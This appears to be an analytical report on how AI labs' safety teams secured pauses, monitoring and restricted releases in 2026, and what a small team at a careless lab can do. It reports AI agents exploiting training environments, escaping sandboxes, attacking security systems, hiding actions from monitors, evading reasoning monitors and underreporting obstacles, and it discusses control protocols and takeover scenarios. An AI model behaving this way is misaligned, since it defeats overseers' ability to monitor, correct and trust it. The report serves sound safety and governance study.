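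Mythos Preview is a stronger case. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic limited the model to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Anthropic as the first AI company to restrict a new model this way. Gizmodo notes that the security effort began around the same time, so concern about one model's abilities seems to have affected both its release and the company's staffing.

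A lab that restricts a model can still earn revenue by selling the restricted abilities to the customers it trusts most, though it loses the much larger public market for them. OpenAI was preparing its own restricted cyber product within days of Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a few partners, and Fortune (2026) reported before the model's launch that the company considered defensive cybersecurity sales a critical source of revenue.

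OpenAI has also acted before an accident. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out stronger safeguards and more testing. Anthropic did something similar that year with its ASL-3 safeguards.

Good evidence supports the weaker claim that a lab may ignore warnings until an accident makes them hard to ignore. In one of OpenAI's training runs before the attack, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the incident that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Anthropic saw bad habits forming in February and acted, losing three days. The two cases were not equally serious, and warnings are easier to recognise once the outcome is known. But noticing a problem early can make the sacrifice much smaller, and so easier to approve.

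### What persuaded the companies

After an accident, a safety team no longer has to convince anyone that the danger is real, and executives are more willing to impose burdens on several teams at once. But people then concentrate on preventing the same accident again. Anthropic's April effort covered its own systems well but neglected outside evaluations, which got several layers of protection only after they had failed.

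A threshold can win support overnight, as it did for Astra, if the lab has already set the test and the consequence. But it does not cover models that fall just below it. Sol was not a Critical model, so a lab that relied only on the Critical threshold would not have tightened its controls before Sol took part in the attack.

Tests of a lab's own models can make preventive measures easier to defend. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 RL environments its reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. To satisfy an automated grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

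A safety team can cite this experiment when an executive asks what a year of checking environments has achieved. But the comparison exaggerates the likely benefit, because Anthropic collected the worst tasks in one place, whereas an unprotected training run would also contain many harmless ones. Also, another AI model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment does not show what would have happened on real computers.

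The same kind of evidence can support a launch. OpenAI built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI cited this result to argue that Astra was ready. If a safety team asks executives to trust test results that count against a launch, it will also have to accept results that favour one, or explain in advance what other evidence it needs.

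An executive sponsor may help less than the sponsor's title suggests. Jakub Pachocki explained the August pause to reporters and spoke in favour of pacing development across labs and countries. He was chief scientist, the same post Ilya Sutskever held when Superalignment ran short of compute. How much Pachocki influenced the decision to pause is not public. But the people asking for a pause in 2026 also had an accident, a threshold and a list of specific security fixes, while Sutskever was asking for years of compute for research that might fail.

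At Anthropic, the security team led an effort that took priority over other work, including research. The effort could take priority only because someone with authority over product and research managers had agreed. Anthropic has not named that person.

### Pressure from staff

After the Hugging Face attack, staff at several labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter that called for coordination on the speed of AI development. The signatories included some of Anthropic's senior leaders, many of its employees, and hundreds of people at OpenAI. OpenAI soon began to call its own pause "pacing".

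Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Four prominent people with safety or ethics responsibilities had recently left, including the head of safety systems. The risk of further departures could plausibly sway an executive, since experienced safety researchers are hard to replace. But not all four publicly blamed a lack of support for safety, and OpenAI has not said that fear of resignations influenced its decision to pause.

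By November, some staff wanted more than a short pause. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic found some unreleased models harder to control in tests. The article relays an Axios investigation that drew on more than two dozen sources. People at the companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside the labs or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had adopted such a policy for its next generation of models.

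The letter probably gave managers a respectable way to discuss slowing down, but its main request was for coordination, which would bind competitors too.

### Asking for rules that bind everyone

Dario Amodei took up the same idea in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that industry and governments coordinate the pace of development, and that countries cooperate on safety. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis supported the essay, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Critics feared that tighter regulation would limit competition and give established companies more influence over the rules.

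Embedded evaluators outside the chain of command could help a safety team because they would see which of the team's requests had gone unanswered. This depends on what the lab lets them look at. OpenAI's agreements with evaluators in November fell short of employee-like access. Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. Safety staff can cite this independent estimate when they ask for more time.

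On 30 November Amodei went further and announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining (the initial stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. He said no particular incident had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his view that six weeks is substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

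In his new essay, Amodei also proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The aim is to stop AI systems from improving each other faster than people can check them. Anthropic started a voluntary 14-day waiting period, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the delay Amodei would accept if his competitors had to wait too. The difference gives some idea of how much competition limits what Anthropic will do alone.

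Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal for common standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI said its own pause had hurt its competitive position, and that it had paused without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. It did not specify how the limits would be enforced.

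Such a rule could solve the problem in the two-lab game. Until it exists, an executive can sincerely support it and still refuse to slow down alone. An executive who also accepts part of the burden now, as Anthropic did with its 14 days, is a better sign for a safety team inside the company.

### Reasons for doubt

Most of what is known about these changes comes from the companies that made them. Outside checks so far have found problems. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this. California's lawsuit also alleges that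 the company disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests.

A pause can also be good publicity. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors may have been reacting to something else, and one day's trading is weak evidence of the eventual cost. If investors do reward caution, a safety team will face less resistance when it asks for a delay, but it will also be harder to tell whether the company would accept a delay that investors disliked.

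In *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, Albergotti (2026) sees OpenAI's decision as ordinary business sense, because a company that sells unreliable products will not last long. This explains why OpenAI would fix agents that ignore instructions, since customers would notice the problem, but not why it would pay to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers.

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, sees another commercial motive. He told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that many people in the industry are sincere about safety, but that the leading labs are also vulnerable to cheaper competitors. Rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones would help protect the leading labs. That is a reason to examine the proposed laws closely, but it is less of an objection to the pauses,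 because they gave competitors time to catch up.

Too many things happened at once to isolate a single cause of OpenAI's August decision. There was the attack, the finding about Astra and the staff letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. American lawmakers were also promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. Minutes of the meetings where OpenAI's leaders discussed the pause would show which arguments they used, though possibly not which one persuaded them.

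### What remained by December 2026

OpenAI's two training pauses had ended, as the company had always intended. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, argued in August that pacing means giving a lab enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay. By that measure, the pauses should be judged mainly by whether OpenAI met its conditions before it restarted training. OpenAI says it did both times, but the September escape showed that its August conditions were incomplete.

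Several controls outlasted the pauses. In November OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools and training its most advanced models without live internet access. It had also reserved a substantial amount of compute for continuous attempts to break out of its own training environment, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Reserved compute is much better protected than compute that managers have to request every quarter, though OpenAI has not said how much it reserved.

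OpenAI had also started to require safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any advanced RL run. It admitted that the industry could not yet make these documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

After its April transfer, Anthropic had moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards by December. The second transfer suggests that the first had not permanently met the need, and that managers had found it tolerable enough to repeat. In late August, access to Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, without cyber safeguards was still limited to selected partners.

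OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it launched the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers therefore waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new version, depending on when in October the company had meant to launch. GPT-6.2 performed about as well as the original Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi says he thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

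In some tests, GPT-6.2 was better than the original Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI has kept the wider monitoring it introduced after the attack on Hugging Face, but it may need new methods to catch as much in later models.

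## What can a safety team do with little support?

The safety staff who won costly changes in 2026 had executives who would at least listen to them. *Ten people on the inside*, published by Buck Shlegeris in January 2025, imagines a lab whose executives barely listen. Ten employees are very worried that misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. The company occasionally mentions AI risk but doesn't take this danger seriously, and it is in a great hurry.

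Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, thought that AI safety researchers spent too much time planning for a responsible lab with a comfortable lead. He thought it very likely that at least some labs would be careless if several were building powerful AI at once, and plausible that a lab well ahead of the others would be careless too.

### Four levels of caution

The most cautious developer on Shlegeris's scale wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in the first year of use, and less than 5% even if a model tries hard to get round the safeguards. He doubts that labs will meet this standard while they compete. A rushed but reasonable developer wants to be careful but has little time. A rushed, unreasonable developer is bad at implementing safety measures and won't make much effort. The last case is a war for survival, in which the developer thinks defeat would be as bad as an AI takeover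 and so accepts far more risk.

The ten people work for a rushed, unreasonable developer. They have some freedom because the company, like many startups, lets staff do what they think is useful without asking first, but they have very little influence over anyone else. The company tolerates them as long as that is easier than firing them.

Shlegeris infers from this that any measure the ten introduce must use little compute, because they have little, and must be easy to comply with, because the company will remove anything that makes other people's work harder. A measure that affects another team's work therefore has to be very simple, but the ten can make their own tools as complicated as they like.

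### The dispute over compute

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's compute. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* who had argued for that figure reasoned that a lab might have about 1,000 researchers, so ten of them would get 1% if everyone had an equal share. The commenter thought the ten could get more because some of their requests would be obviously reasonable for several purposes, such as monitoring internal use or training a model to give forecasts and advice.

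Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also started from 1% but reduced it because safety researchers usually need less compute than the people who train new models. He also assumed that their work is less useful to the company than other research, since otherwise somebody would already be doing it. He ended up at about 0.3%, or perhaps 1% for an unusually well-chosen group.

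OpenAI's experience supports the lower figures, since even its Superalignment team reportedly received only 1–2%. Another commenter thought that 3% of a lab's compute would probably exceed what OpenAI had promised that team. Suppose again that a lab has 100 units of compute in the first year and three times as much in each later year. Over four years, 3% comes to 120 units, compared with 20 on the narrowest reading of OpenAI's promise. At 0.3%, the ten would get 12 units.

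Shah doesn't think the disagreement matters much, because a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%. Whether he is right depends on how efficient the work is. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the compute of the workloads it covers. The table shows roughly how much of a lab's work the ten could monitor with their whole budget at that overhead, and at a hypothetical overhead of 1%.

| Share of the lab's compute | What the figure assumes | Work covered at 20% overhead | Work covered at 1% overhead |
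|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Some requests also serve other purposes | 15% | All of it, with two-thirds of the budget left |
| 1% | Every researcher gets an equal share | 5% | All of it |
| 0.3% | Safety staff need less, and the company values their work less | 1.5% | 30% |

The ten-person team would gain more from a monitor with lower overhead than from a larger budget. At 1% overhead, even the smallest budget covers twice as much work as the largest does at 20%. But ten people can't do much of the engineering this requires while also running the monitor.

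### Changing other people's work

Shah's biggest objection was that "there are approximately zero useful things" a team can do without making somebody's work harder. He thought Shlegeris underestimated how complicated a lab's systems are and how many requirements they must meet. The commenter who had called 3% too high agreed. Much software only just works, and its owner has moved on to something else, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that justifies the risk of breaking it.

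One reply was that Shah was generalising too much from Google, where the systems that serve customers are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mainly work on the lab's internal use of its models. Shah then allowed that asynchronous monitoring of internal use was probably an exception. The monitor would review a model's actions after they happened instead of holding up each one for approval. This would still disrupt some people's work, but he thought the team could manage it.

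That exception is important because it covers much of the monitor that safety teams have been asking for, though not all of its protection. If an agent takes ten minutes to copy a file it shouldn't have, and the monitor reads the logs every hour, the team will find out only after the file has been copied. A monitor that blocks the copy needs the cooperation of whoever runs the agents.

In December 2025, Shah explained more fully to the podcast host Rob Wiblin why safety changes are hard to make. A model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps 100 requirements at once, including following instructions, running quickly and speaking several languages. Changing the training to improve safety may unexpectedly make something else worse. Shah argued that Google DeepMind does care about safety but can make only a few such changes at a time. He advises people who want a lab to adopt something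 to treat the company as apathetic rather than hostile.

Shah works for one of these companies, and some of its critics would choose a less flattering word than "apathetic". The practical advice still holds up fairly well. A team that expects apathy rather than hostility will write down exactly what engineers have to do and show that it won't damage anything else they are responsible for, instead of looking for ways to apply pressure. This is easier to try first, and if a manager turns down a complete and harmless proposal, the refusal suggests that the obstacle may be more than apathy.

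### Who the ten are, and what they can find out

Several people in the discussion doubted that ten typical safety researchers would achieve much. Shah thought a very well-selected group might achieve something, but saw no reason to assume a careless lab would have one. One participant conceded in reply that at least some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which is unusual but not unknown among AI safety researchers.

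Shah has since seen a similar need at Google DeepMind, where the team now has more ideas than it can implement. He told Wiblin that over the past year or two he had increasingly needed people who want to do the obvious thing and get it into the product, and fewer who want to find the ideal method and publish a paper about it. A small team with no influence has even more reason to recruit this way, because even excellent theorists would have trouble persuading anyone to give them access to logs.

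A safety team of ten may not know which logs exist. One commenter warned that a lab might restrict information between teams, so that the ten would have to find somebody inside every risky project to check it for them. With enough automation, a lab might also do its most important work in a small trusted group that the ten didn't know about. Shah replied that poor communication is normal in any fast-moving organisation with more than 1,000 people unless the organisation actively works to prevent it.

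If the lab merely communicates poorly, a safety team member who has lunch with the infrastructure engineers every week can fix part of the problem. But if executives are keeping a project secret, persistent questions may annoy them and lead them to restrict the team's freedom.

### Work the team can do by itself

The safest first step is a measure that the team's ten members can run alone. They could copy the logs of the lab's coding agents each night, have a model rank the sessions by how suspicious they look, and read the top 50 in the morning. The ranking system could be very elaborate without adding work for other teams, since the safety team would maintain it. All they need from colleagues is permission to read the logs. But when they find something alarming, they still have to persuade someone else to stop it.

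A safety team can also tie safety measures to something the company wants. Shah suggested combining monitoring of internal use with analyses that a careless developer would find useful. For example, the same logs could show where agents get stuck and waste compute, and a research manager might defend the system for that reason alone. Another commenter pointed to measures that catch attempts to get round a product's safeguards, which customers may value.

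When a safety system also serves another purpose, such as finding wasted compute, the safety team should check that the company wouldn't have adopted it anyway. The system can also drift away from its original purpose. If managers care only about wasted compute, they will ask for improvements in finding waste, and the part that looks for dangerous behaviour may be out of date when the team needs it.

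Safety measures outside the model are easier to change later. Shah explained that Google DeepMind mostly responds to new safety problems with filters around the model, because engineers can aim a filter at a particular problem and update it without retraining. Filters can't solve everything, but a team with little influence will find it easier to get permission for a filter that an engineer can switch off in a minute than for a change to the next model's training.

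It also helps to choose measures that the team can reverse if they prove mistaken. Shah said that two or three years before his interview, many people wanted to add more alignment research to training data so that models would be better at helping with it. Opinion has since moved towards filtering this research out, partly because a misaligned model could learn from it how people plan to detect misalignment. Ten people who had used up all their goodwill on the first idea would then have had to ask for the opposite.

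### Help from outside

Shlegeris expected that far more people outside a careless lab would worry about catastrophe than inside it, and that these outsiders could do much of the safety work. If the careless lab is well ahead, he suggested, more careful labs should perhaps prioritise safety research that the leader can adopt over reducing the risk from their own products. If several labs are roughly equal, he suggested that the ten safety staff at the careless lab concentrate on preventing a disaster there, while people at other labs do the research that benefits everyone.

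Redwood's research on AI control, meaning safeguards intended to work even if a model is misaligned, shows that outside work can influence a lab. Shah said it had been the most useful external research for Google DeepMind. The company had always planned to monitor its models, and Redwood supplied a way to compare monitoring schemes by how safe and how useful they are. This was easy to adopt because it improved something the lab already meant to do. A proposal the lab had never wanted would have needed a much stronger advocate inside.

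Outsiders often can't see the systems they are trying to protect. Daniel Tan, who writes about alignment research, suggested in May 2026 that labs have probably accumulated alignment findings they can never publish, because the findings reveal too much about how they train their models. If so, outsiders will sometimes spend months on a problem a lab has already solved, or design a method for a kind of training the lab no longer uses. The ten can prevent some of this by telling outside researchers which published problems are still worth working on. The team needs a clear rule about what its members may say, as the dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 showed.

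### Evidence, and the days after an incident

A small safety team can collect evidence to change executives' minds. A recording of the company's own agent disabling a log is harder to ignore than an abstract argument about misaligned models. Before running a test, the team should ask an executive what result would justify a costly measure. The executive may refuse to answer, but one who does answer will find it harder to dismiss the result later.

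One commenter pointed out that a very irresponsible lab might stop the team from publishing such evidence, or from doing the research at all, because the results could hurt the company. Staff could run the tests elsewhere, but then the lab's executives might not believe the results. The commenter didn't know how to resolve this. As a partial solution, outsiders could publish the method and the team could repeat the test privately on the lab's own models.

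A safety team can also prepare for an incident, since executives who refused a measure may ask for one afterwards. The team should write the code in advance, test it on a few workloads, estimate the compute it needs, and list the engineers whose help it requires. An executive can approve a plan like that in a day. Without it, the team spends the first weeks after an incident on design work, and other managers may lose interest before there is anything to install.

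Preparation has limits, since the team may not foresee the next incident, or the lab may not survive it. Another participant in the discussion therefore suggested putting some effort into fail-safes, which are meant to avert the worst outcomes even if much else goes wrong. One example would be a tested procedure for shutting down all the lab's agents at once. Colleagues have little reason to object to it, because it does nothing on an ordinary day.

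### Greenblatt's plans A to D

In October 2025, Greenblatt sorted strategies for dealing with misaligned AI by how much willingness there is to act, and labelled them A to D. AI 2040, a scenario for the future of AI that he and others published in July 2026, uses the same letters. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the later versions.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they do |
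|---|---|---|
| A | The American and Chinese governments | Agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance |
| B | The American government | Sabotage rival projects to gain time |
| C | The leading lab | Use up its lead on safety work |
| D | A few people inside the lab | Reduce the risk while the lab races ahead |

AI 2040 also includes Plan S, which would shut down development entirely, but does not recommend it, arguing that such an agreement would be unstable. Shlegeris's ten people are in Plan D, which Zvi described in July as the path the world was mostly still on.

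Plan C requires much more of a company. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a draft that Greenblatt co-wrote, assumes that a lab is one to 12 months ahead and that its leaders would slow down for several months. Even then, the draft calls a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome, and it predicts that real companies will behave less reasonably than the plan recommends. In Plan D, the lab may go on training more capable models, and the safety team can't stop it.

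The plans mainly help a safety team judge which requests are realistic. At a Plan D lab, proposing to delay the next model by three months will probably use up the leadership's goodwill towards the team and achieve nothing. At a lab closer to Plan C, a team that requests only measures that require little sacrifice is asking for too little. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next model by six weeks suggests that a lab can move some way from Plan D towards Plan C, so a team should reconsider its requests whenever the leadership makes a concession.

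The draft also discusses a careful leading lab that stops, lets its rivals overtake it and gives them its safety research. According to the draft, this is very unlikely to be politically possible inside a company, because chief executives will push to stay ahead. Rivals might also fail to use the research properly, although the draft notes that a lab has a selfish reason to believe this.

### Staying or leaving

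Shlegeris believes ten people can reduce the risk substantially, which seems to imply that fewer of them should resign. He usually advises people not to leave a lab that has very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where so many people would try to put reasonable measures in place that one more adds much less. Shah also generally favours working on a company's safety team, because he thinks these teams probably have the most influence on what labs do technically to make AI safe. He leads such a team, so he knows the work well and has an interest in recruiting for it.

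The case for leaving a lab depends partly on what else the person could do. Most of the former lab staff Shlegeris had talked to left because they found the work very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. A researcher who can invent methods that five labs adopt may well do more good outside. Someone who is good at getting a lab to install a monitor is harder to replace there, and has less to offer an organisation with no models of its own.

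Trust in the leadership also matters. A former OpenAI employee wrote in the discussion that distrust of the leadership, rather than the company's safety policies, had been a significant reason for leaving. The same person admitted that many policies safety staff had pushed for were mostly for show. Someone who no longer believes what executives say can't easily tell whether a promised measure is coming, and may be wasting years on it. The lab may also point to its safety team in public as proof that it cares about safety while ignoring the team's advice.

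A public resignation can draw attention to a problem, but an employee can do it only once, and it may make things harder for those who stay. One commenter feared that a lab might conclude that people who worry about misalignment always cause trouble, and stop hiring them. An undecided employee could set a date and a condition in advance, such as leaving in June if the monitor still doesn't cover the training runs, and tell a colleague, which makes it harder to keep putting off the decision.

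### Whistleblower law

Staff can also stay and report a danger to someone outside the company. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has given specific protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. They are protected even if they are mistaken, provided they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

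The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A complaint that managers turned down a useful monitor would not qualify for protection by itself. It might qualify if the lab had promised that monitor in its published safety framework, because the act requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A precise framework therefore gives a weak safety team some legal protection that a vague framework doesn't.

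Legal protection also depends on whom the employee tells. SB 53 covers reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or certain colleagues with the power to investigate, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and share what comes through it with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A warning could then reach them even if a manager would have ignored it.

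Anonymity protects a leaker less on a small team. If only ten people have seen a document and it appears in a newspaper, the company has ten suspects. One commenter thought whistleblowing and anonymous leaks would combine well with concrete evidence of risk, but the more concrete the evidence is, the more easily the company can trace the leak.

Other laws cover some of the gaps. Federal trade secret law lets people disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do so solely to report a suspected breach of the law. Anthropic's staff gained further protection when the company went public in November 2026, because federal law protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud. This could include misleading shareholders about safety. In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August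 2026. It protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

These laws mostly help after the company has already punished someone. An employee who loses a job may have to sue and wait a long time for a decision. SB 53 makes such a case easier to win, because once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Anyone considering a report should still see a lawyer before copying any documents, because a company can dismiss someone for taking files that the report didn't need.
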